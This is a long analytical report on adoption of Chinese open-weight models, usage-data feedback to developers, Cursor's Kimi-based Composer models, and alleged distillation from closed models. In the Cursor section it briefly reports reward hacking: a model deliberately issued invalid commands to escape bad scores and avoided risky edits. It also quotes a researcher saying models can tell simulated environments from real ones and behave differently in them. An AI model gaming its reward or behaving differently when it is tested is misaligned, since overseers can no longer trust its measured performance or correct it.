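| Models | About 1,500 language models | 851,000 models of all kinds, including image, speech and video |
| Period | Downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 | Models created from August 2024 to August 2025 |
| What counts as a download | Every request, with spikes removed until July 2025 | At most one per user per day |
| Developers in the total | Selected American, Chinese and European organisations | Everyone, including individuals and online groups |
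| China's share | 56% | 17.1% |

The last difference between the methods matters most. In Longpre and colleagues' data, unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8% of downloads and international or online groups for another 23.8%, and neither share counts towards any country. Many of these groups repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounts for 16.4% of all downloads. When it publishes a compressed copy of a Qwen model, the downloads count towards the group rather than Alibaba or China.

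*Economies of Open Intelligence* and *The ATOM Report* agree far more closely than their headline figures suggest. If only American and Chinese developers are counted, China's share is 52% in the first and 61% in the second, whose data run seven months longer. Both also show China overtaking the United States in 2025.

The two studies disagree more about which Chinese company leads. Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%, whereas Lambert and Brand count seven times as many downloads for Qwen as for DeepSeek. This is probably partly because the daily limit per user removes repeated requests, which inflate the download counts of small models. Repackaged copies also contribute to the difference, and DeepSeek's R1 drew exceptional attention in the year that Longpre and colleagues studied.

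### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 400 models through a single interface and publishes how many tokens each model processes. These figures measure the amount of use, which downloads cannot. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that they exclude use through developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms, private machines and consumer apps. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a measure but rejected it, because its customers are a limited group and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Launches also distort the data, since developers test new models on a large scale as soon as they appear, as the investor Tunguz notes.

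In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 252 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as a year earlier. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion of them and American models 13.94 trillion, a ratio of 11.9 to 1. But the Chinese and American figures cover only the nine models on the weekly list, and only two of those are American, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Models outside the list processed the other 72 trillion tokens. If American companies had made all of those models, the ratio would be 1.9 to 1.

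One model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, processed 100 trillion tokens that week, or 40% of the platform's total. Yicai Global reports that it had processed 65 trillion the week before. Largely because of this increase, the listed Chinese models' share of all tokens rose from 53% to 66% in one week.

Older OpenRouter figures depend just as much on the denominator. *The 2025 State of AI Report*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open models had about 30% of the platform's tokens (Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark, 2026). Some news outlets presented the data as if they covered the world. ARY News, for example, ran an article titled *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, but its figure was the Chinese models' peak share on OpenRouter.

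| Time | Share of tokens | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Open models, about 30% | The whole platform | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Chinese models, 72.7% | The ten most used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| Late February 2026 | Chinese models, 61% | The ten most used models of any kind | ITC.ua |
| Late February 2026 | Chinese models, at least 44% | The whole platform | Arithmetic from ITC.ua |
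| June 2026 | Open-weight models, 69.1% | All models identified by name | Tunguz |
| Late November 2026 | Chinese models, 92% | The nine most used models | Arithmetic from etnet |
| Late November 2026 | Chinese models, at least 66% | The whole platform | Arithmetic from etnet |

Even on the most cautious reading, Chinese models went from a small part of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it in about a year. Many of the customers are American. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites Lindy, a startup that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and, according to its chief executive, saves millions. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* repeats a claim that such models rose from 4.5% of business users' tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026, though RedMonk doesn't name the original report.

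Businesses were not always the main users of open models. In the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, roleplay made up 52% of the use of these models, and programming between 15% and 20%. Programming has since become more important across the platform, and so have agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps. An agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, so one job can use many times as many tokens as a conversation. Part of the growth in tokens comes from this change in use rather than from more users.

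### The share of all use and spending

OpenRouter's share of all AI use is unknown. Lisk (2026) studied demand on the platform and had to assume a size for the total market because nobody observes it directly. Revenue gives a rough idea of scale. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the company was earning $140 million a year in July 2026. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts the company's fee at about 5%. If the revenue came from that fee, customers were spending around $2.8 billion a year on models through the platform. That is less than 1% of what large American technology companies invested in 2025, which suggests that OpenRouter is a small part of the market, although investment is not the same as sales.

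The best available figures for open models as a whole come from a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Longpre and colleagues cite. In that paper, closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, and open models for the other 20% and 5%. On those figures, closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use. The economist Demirer found an even larger difference in price, with open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured capability.

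The share of use has probably risen since then, but spending may not have kept pace. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* puts the price of V4.1-Flash-1017 on OpenRouter at about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. The input price is so low because hosts charge very little for text they have already processed. The estimates here assume that 95% of tokens are input. The 100 trillion tokens of late November would then have cost customers about $4 million. Claude Opus 5.5 processed only 6.55 trillion tokens, about a fifteenth as many. If it costs as much as the earlier Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, customers would have paid $39 million at full price, or about $11 million with a 90% discount on input. They would therefore have spent roughly three to ten times as much on the closed model.

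Cheap open models don't necessarily take customers from closed ones. Lisk estimated how users responded to price changes over 27 weeks. When one product became 10% more expensive, use of another product of the same type (open or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average. Users switched much less between open and closed models. Some of the growth in the use of open models may therefore come from work that nobody would have paid to do with a closed model.

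### Surveys and the claim about startups

Surveys can reach people who run models on their own machines, whose use neither OpenRouter nor Hugging Face can observe. But a survey may count a company that tried a model once the same as one that depends on it, and respondents don't always know which model they are using. A programmer using Cursor's own model, for example, may not realise that it was built from a Chinese one.

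Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that about 80% of startups that use open-source AI run on Chinese models, according to ITC.ua. People often leave out the condition and say that 80% of American startups use Chinese models, which is the best-known figure about companies. If one startup in four built on open models, for example, his estimate would mean that 20% of all startups used Chinese ones.

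Casado's figure is plausible for the group he described. It is close to China's share of new derivatives (70%) and of tokens among the leading open models (72.7%). Those shares also compare open models only with one another. But his figure is one investor's impression, presumably formed from the companies he meets.

### What the counts leave out

Download counts do not show how much people use a model or whether its developer gets anything back. Token counts show only how much it is used. More than 40 companies serve V4.1-Flash-1017 through OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber, so the weekly total of 100 trillion tokens does not show how many tokens DeepSeek processed itself and could therefore record. Alibaba can study what others have built on Qwen because derivatives are public, but the number of derivatives does not show whether any contained something worth using in the next model.

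## Whether use sends training data back to the developer

Usage data, the first of the six channels, reach the developer mainly through first-party use.

### Where the record of a request goes

Suppose a programmer asks a DeepSeek model, working as an agent, to repair a program that fails a test. The model reads the files, changes some code, runs the test, gets an error message, tries again and succeeds. A record of the session contains the request, the failed attempt, the reason it failed and the working repair. Who can keep that record depends on where the model runs.

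| Where the model runs | Who can record the session | What reaches the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or programming interface | The developer, and any company whose product passed the request on | Requests, answers, ratings and the results of the agent's actions |
| Another company's hosting service | The host, and any gateway or product in between | Nothing, unless one of them shares it |
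| The user's own machine | The user or the user's employer | Nothing, unless the user sends or publishes it |

On the first route, DeepSeek can record the results of an agent's actions as well as the conversation. The agent has to send each result back to the model before the model can choose the next step, so error messages and passed tests go through DeepSeek's servers. Only the programmer's editor registers what happens afterwards, including whether the programmer kept a repair or later removed it. The company behind an editor such as Cursor can collect that information, which is a better sign of a good answer than anything in the conversation.

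The second route carries a great deal of traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter handled in its busy last week of November. Together AI, a competitor, reports over 400 trillion a month. Fireworks also says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models that customers have specialised with their own data. A few very large customers could account for much of that traffic, and the figure does not show whose base models they used. But companies that train a model on private data to get ahead of their competitors have little reason to send the resulting records to the original developer.

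Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models through hosting companies faster than they install them on their own machines. Neither route usually gives the developer data from that use. A host could share or sell its records if its customers agreed, but a company can run a model on its own machines for years without the developer knowing that anyone uses it.

### What the terms of service allow

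Under its terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) may use requests and answers to improve its services and the technology behind them. It promises to remove identifying details first and to use the material only "to a minimal extent". Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it trains its models on user input, among other data, and stores users' data in China. User input covers prompts, uploaded files, feedback and chat history, according to the policy text in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

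European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data in this way. DeepSeek relies mainly on "legitimate interests", which lets a company process personal data without consent when its reasons outweigh the person's interest in privacy. It also cites consent in some cases.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek can train on data sent through its programming interface, which businesses use. The general terms cover the interface, but a separate agreement for developers neither permits nor rules out training on their data (DeepSeek, 2025). Since the separate agreement supplements the general terms, DeepSeek can probably train on this data too. A company that builds a product on the interface is responsible for its own customers' personal data and must have a legal basis for passing it to DeepSeek.

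Other developers have different rules about which data they train on. OpenAI (2026) may train the models behind ChatGPT on what users provide, unless they opt out. Mistral may train on conversations from its free plan, unless the user opts out. According to its *Privacy* page, Mistral does not train on data sent through its API or, by default, on paying subscribers' conversations. Terms like these give a developer plenty of casual conversation to train on but much less professional work, which would teach it more about difficult tasks.

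DeepSeek's terms give it wider rights over user data than Mistral's, but publishing the weights makes those rights easy to avoid. A business that doesn't want its code stored in China can use the same model through an American host. Customers with the most valuable data are often the most careful about where they send it, so DeepSeek probably loses a larger share of the useful data than of the total tokens. A closed developer has more control because its customers can't use the model elsewhere without its approval.

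These are permissions, and they don't establish how much user data any company has actually put into a model.

### From a record to a training example

Most raw records are useless for training. A developer first removes personal details, spam and duplicates, then the many requests that its model already handles well. A remaining record may be valuable just for its question, because the developer can replace the old answer with a better one from a person or a stronger model and train on that.

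Developers can also use the records to form preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. The label may come from a rating, or from a user who asked for a second answer and then continued with it. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The method works well for tone and helpfulness, but it can also teach the model to give confident wrong answers, because people sometimes prefer them.

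For programming and agents, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Cursor has described a simple version in unusual detail. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turned more than 400 million requests a day into training data. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

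0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its score learns to output nothing when its chance of being right is lower. Users produce the score as they work, so nobody has to label anything.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per user hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers, who see fewer wrong suggestions, but it is different from learning to solve harder problems.

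Chat logs are not enough for reinforcement learning on longer tasks, because the model has to attempt the same task several times. This requires a working copy of the program, the tools and a way of checking the result, none of which a chat log contains. A company that makes programming tools can reconstruct them far more easily than one that only answers requests, but even its copy is imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it.

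Developers can also create such tasks without any users. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on simulated sessions with software tools. People still have to prepare much of the remaining material. According to The Low Down's translation of the unconfirmed transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting, Liang said that half of the company's core researchers were labelling data and that good annotation cost as much in China as in the United States. DeepSeek already had one of the world's best-known chatbots at the time, and it would hardly have assigned so many core researchers to labelling if its chat logs had contained the data it needed.

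### Cursor's Composer models and Kimi

Cursor built its Composer models by improving an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with the help of its own users. They are the best-documented example of a company doing this.

Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model, in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Others soon identified the base model as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this on 20 March in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), which described an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, from Cursor, also names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Neither company mentioned an arrangement to send usage data to Moonshot.

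Cursor had a commercial reason to want its own model, because it sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out. Starting from Kimi spared it the cost of training a base model. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. By his account, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for further training as Moonshot had used to train the base.

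Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning to a wide range of programming tasks, chosen to reflect common uses of its product. The model had the same tools as in the real editor, supplied by a second copy of Cursor's production system. It made several attempts at each task, and training reinforced the better ones.

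Cursor tested the result on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' working sessions. CursorBench tasks are vaguer and larger than the public ones. The median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code rather than 7 to 10.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
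|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 14.4 (10.9) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 8.6 (0.7) |

The figures in brackets use Moonshot's own scores for Kimi, which are higher than those Cursor measured with its software. The gain is largest on the test that most resembles Cursor's product and, on Moonshot's figures, almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual. Knowing how people use a product seems to have helped most with that product. The gain on CursorBench brought Composer 2 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). That is impressive for a company of Cursor's size, though Cursor both designed the test and trained the model.

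The technical report does not show how much of the gain came from usage data rather than from the extra code, the reinforcement learning method or the computing power. The simulated tasks imitate real sessions, so they indirectly use what Cursor knows about its customers.

Cursor has separately measured the effect of training directly on customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, converts users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, checks the new version for faults and releases it. In a comparison between versions of the earlier Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' programs 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These improvements are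 modest, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day may accumulate many of them.

Users' reactions can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to notice both habits and change the scoring. Such problems would be much harder to detect for a developer that received only the logs and didn't control the product.

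Jackson and colleagues stress that the method works best when the data come from the same version of the model that is in training. This limits what Moonshot could gain even if Cursor shared all its session data. The sessions record the behavior of Composer, which has had a great deal of further training, and Kimi would make different mistakes. Moonshot could still reuse the requests as tasks, but it would have to generate new attempts with its own model and chips.

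Cursor soon needed training material that its users could not provide. During training, the model began to solve most of its practice problems, so the company created harder ones. It trained the next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Ordinary requests are limited as training material because people mostly ask for things they expect the model to manage.

Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi checkpoint, but Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the computing power and the two companies' combined data. Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, appeared in July 2026, and SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. Cursor (2026) called the next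 version, Grok 4.6, an early result of what the two could build together. Data that Cursor gathered while its customers used a descendant of Kimi can now help an American competitor of Moonshot. In the feedback calculation, this adds to h, the improvement that rivals draw from use, and adds little or nothing to g.

Kimi's release accounts for at most part of Cursor's data, because Cursor already had customers and a record of their work before Composer 2 existed. Kimi gave Cursor a cheaper way to turn that record into a competitive model.

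### What studies of search engines found

Economists have studied data feedback for longer in other industries. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright published a theoretical model in 2023 in which competing firms improve their products with customer data. They distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everybody, from learning within a user, where a product adapts to the person who uses it. Learning across users favours the firm with more customers. Learning within a user makes customers reluctant to leave, because a new supplier would have to learn their habits from the beginning. The size of the advantage from data depends on the shape of the learning curve, and a firm far ahead in data gains little if both firms have reached the flat part.

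Most of the measurements come from search engines, because they record every query and click. Using Yahoo's search logs, Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found that results improved as more people searched for the same words, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about the people searching. Some of this could reflect differences between the queries themselves. Tobias Klein and colleagues addressed that problem with an experiment on the algorithm of Cliqz, a small German search engine, in which they changed only the amount of past search data available to it. With enough data, Cliqz could produce results of similar quality to Google's, and the remaining differences came mainly from rare queries.

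A large data advantage may still matter little in the market. Hunt Allcott and colleagues combined a field experiment on American users with records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They concluded that sharing Google's query and click data with Microsoft would change market shares only slightly. Habit and users' mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality explained more of Google's lead.

The comparison with language models has limits. A search engine needs data about a particular query to answer it well, but a language model can apply what it learned from one program to another it has never seen, so each new record should improve it less. Language models can also be trained on problems that a computer marks, while a search engine can learn what people want only from their behaviour. On the other hand, a long agent session can show exactly where a model went wrong, whereas a click reveals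 little about why a result was useful. These studies also contain nothing like Cursor's use of Kimi, because no search engine publishes its finished product for competitors to run.

### Diminishing returns

Klein and colleagues' result about rare queries has a counterpart in the training of language models, where error typically falls as a small power of the amount of data. Researchers at OpenAI found an exponent of roughly −0.1 for pre-training text in 2020. Usage data may follow a different curve, but the same exponent serves as an illustration:

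error ∝ data^(−0.1)

Doubling the data reduces the error by about 7% (2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93). Ten times the data reduces it by about 21%, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

The exponent also limits the feedback gain. Suppose a 1% fall in error brings 3% more use, and half of the developer's relevant training data come from recorded use. The recorded data then grow by 3% and the total by 1.5%, which reduces the error by a further 0.15%, a gain of 0.15. If users move to other hosts and the developer records only a tenth as much, usage data make up about 9% of a smaller total, and the gain drops to about 0.03.

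Even if every relevant example came from recorded use, the loop would sustain itself only if a 1% fall in error brought 10% more use. That may happen for a while, because adoption has responded sharply to small leads in quality, but users can leave just as easily when a competitor gains a small lead.

### Saving chips or collecting records

When a developer lets other companies host its model, it saves chips but loses the records of what users do with the model. Under export controls, the savings and the loss are less equal than they appear.

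If DeepSeek's own service handled 1 trillion tokens a day and other hosts handled another 9 trillion, DeepSeek would need about 26,000 more H100s to take over the rest, based on the earlier estimate of about 2,900 per trillion. That is more chips than its whole reported stock. Taking over that traffic would give DeepSeek ten times as many records, which, with the exponent above, would reduce error by at most 21%, or by about 16% if half of its current training data came from other sources. DeepSeek could instead use the extra chips to complete a training run the size of Qwen3-Max's in about 17 days, or about twenty such runs in a year.

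The developer also has plenty of records without those users. Cursor needs billions of tokens for each of its five-hour cycles. A service that handles 1 trillion tokens a day processes about 200 billion in that time, so DeepSeek would probably have enough even if most were unusable or their owners had opted out. But it would lack records like Cursor's, which connect an answer with what a professional did with it afterwards. Taking traffic back from other hosts would not supply these records. DeepSeek would need a popular product of its own for programmers or office workers.

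Companies with such products regard their users as central to training. Cursor advertises that real interactions help it ship an improved Composer several times a day, and Jackson and colleagues argue that no simulation captures the person who directs the model. Liang takes nearly the opposite view. According to The Low Down's translation, he told investors that the first goal of DeepSeek's models is to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that speeds up the company's research brings the next version sooner. He considers usefulness to other people a bonus.

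Liang's position fits a company that publishes its weights, and he may have adopted it partly because DeepSeek cannot serve everyone. He also describes a feedback loop in which the company keeps every record. DeepSeek's engineers can observe the whole task, judge the result as experts and turn a failure into a training problem the same day. Cursor similarly relied on its own staff when it built CursorBench. This kind of loop depends on the model's quality and the chips available to run it, and it would work just as well if DeepSeek had never published a model.

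## Training new models on the outputs of existing ones

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can help a developer catch up. The developer can use outputs from open-weight models, which are available to everyone, or from closed frontier models, which it has to query through their owners' services. Progress made by distilling closed models depends little on wide use of open-weight models, although it can look like a result of an open ecosystem.

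### How one model learns from another

The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or requests from its own users. The developer then sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the output includes it. After discarding answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in other fine-tuning.

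Filtering can make the training set better than the teacher's average work. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. Sixteen attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁶). If a computer can check the results, the developer can keep only the correct solutions. Filtering works much less well on problems the teacher rarely solves. At a success rate of 0.1%, sixteen attempts produce a correct solution less than 2% of the time.

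A teacher model can also grade answers. While training R1, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs in which one was clearly better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. This is one of the few documented cases of usage data going into a DeepSeek model, though the users supplied only the questions.

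The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from its full output probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of, typically, more than 100,000. After the words "the road is", a teacher might give 60% to "wet", 30% to "icy" and 10% to "closed", and then write "wet". If s is the probability that the student gives to a word, training minimises one of these two quantities:

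text only: −log s(wet)

full probabilities: −0.6 log s(wet) − 0.3 log s(icy) − 0.1 log s(closed)

The second is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on text alone leads to the same result on average, because over many samples the teacher writes "icy" 30% of the time, but it takes many more examples. Anyone who can run the teacher's weights can get its full probabilities, which are easiest to use when both models share a vocabulary. Closed services normally return only text, or text with a few of the most likely alternatives.

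In 2015, Google researchers introduced the version of distillation that uses probabilities, for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner heads a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that distillation is now often just a way to produce training data, and that large developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones.

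### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-documented open example. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own 671-billion-parameter model, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company trained the model on problems with checkable answers, sampling 16 attempts at each and rewarding the correct ones. This raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added a few thousand examples in a more readable style and trained further, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

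DeepSeek next used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on the text of these examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Four were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The largest of each beat o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). On the AIME, DeepSeek reported 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 63.6% for o1-mini. Newer models have long since passed all these scores.

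DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base using reinforcement learning without a teacher, and that model reached only 47.0%. A small model rarely produces a good solution by itself, so it gets few rewards to learn from, whereas a teacher model's outputs give it complete solutions from the start.

The students were very cheap to train. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the 32-billion-parameter student took:

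6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is roughly 1,100 hours of H100 time, or about one two-thousandth of what the same formula gives for pre-training V3-Base. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the student, and DeepSeek had already trained the teacher. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that distillation saves computing power when a teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a developer has to train a teacher to make a single student, it is generally better to train the smaller model in the ordinary way.

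Some accounts of DeepSeek's costs overstate the role of distillation. Kotasthane and colleagues compare DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training R1 with the hundreds of millions that American developers reportedly spend, and name distillation as one of two reasons for the difference. But the $294,000 covers only the work done on top of V3-Base, most of it reinforcement learning, and excludes the much higher cost of V3-Base itself.

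V3-Base may nevertheless have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's web data included many answers from those models that people had posted online. They deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. Any developer that trains on recent web pages probably also trains on some answers from its competitors' models.

### Open models as a public source of training data

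The MIT licence on R1 lets anyone train other models on its outputs, and American developers soon did so. Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning dataset, published in April 2025, contains about 735,000 solutions to programming problems that R1 generated. Its OpenMathReasoning dataset has 3.2 million solutions to mathematics problems from R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Nvidia also used R1's outputs to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a published reasoning model based on one of Meta's Llama models.

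DeepSeek can download these datasets, but it could have generated R1's answers itself, and training a model on its own unselected answers teaches it almost nothing new. The useful information comes from what Nvidia added, such as its collections of problems, its checks on the solutions and its experiments on which examples help most. Those additions may well have saved Chinese developers some work, but they were equally available to Nvidia's American competitors, so they do very little to improve DeepSeek's position relative to its rivals.

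Distillation from open models mostly helps developers whose own models are weaker than the teacher model. A company with a stronger model than R1 has little reason to train on R1's answers to mathematics problems, although it may still study R1's methods. The developer of the best open-weight model has no better open model to learn from. Distillation from open models therefore helps weaker developers approach the level of the best open model but does little to bring that model closer to the frontier. For China as a whole, it can increase the number of companies with good models without improving on the country's best model.

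### The allegations about closed models

A developer needs access to a closed model to distil it. Millions of downloads of the developer's own weights do not help it get that access, and a company that has never published anything could also distil the model. Some developers have permission, and Clubic's *Guerre de l'IA* reports that Apple has a contractual right to distil Google's Gemini. The dispute is about developers without such a right. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

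Suspicions go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic gave figures for three companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, it accused seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists more figures from that report.

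| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

The other two companies accused in September were Xiaomi and SenseTime. An earlier figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, overlaps with the later one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

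US security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, along with Claude. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

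Even the largest alleged volume, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, is small compared with a pre-training dataset. At 1,000 tokens of usable output per exchange, it would total 151 billion tokens, or 0.4% of what Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3-Max. But it would be a very large fine-tuning dataset, with nearly 190 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6, the outputs would have cost about $3.8 million, plus the cost of the prompts.

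Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. The amount of computing needed gives this argument only limited support. Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on those 151 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in two days. Anthropic's own computing capacity would have produced the answers. However, a Chinese developer needs many chips to train the base model that it fine-tunes and to do any reinforcement learning afterwards, so controls still limit what it can do with the answers. Anthropic supports the controls and competes with the accused companies, so it has an interest in making this argument.

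One part of the September report does connect distillation with adoption. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its answers. According to Infobae, Moonshot passed on about 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. At that rate, such requests would make up about an eighth of Moonshot's alleged total for May to July. If the allegation is true, users of a popular service supply its developer with realistic questions, and a closed model supplies better answers than the developer's own model could. A developer can do this only with requests that reach it.

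### Replies and evidence

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. He blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China, but named no company. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. ASIS International reports that he was more concerned that they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

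After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 on coding tests, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

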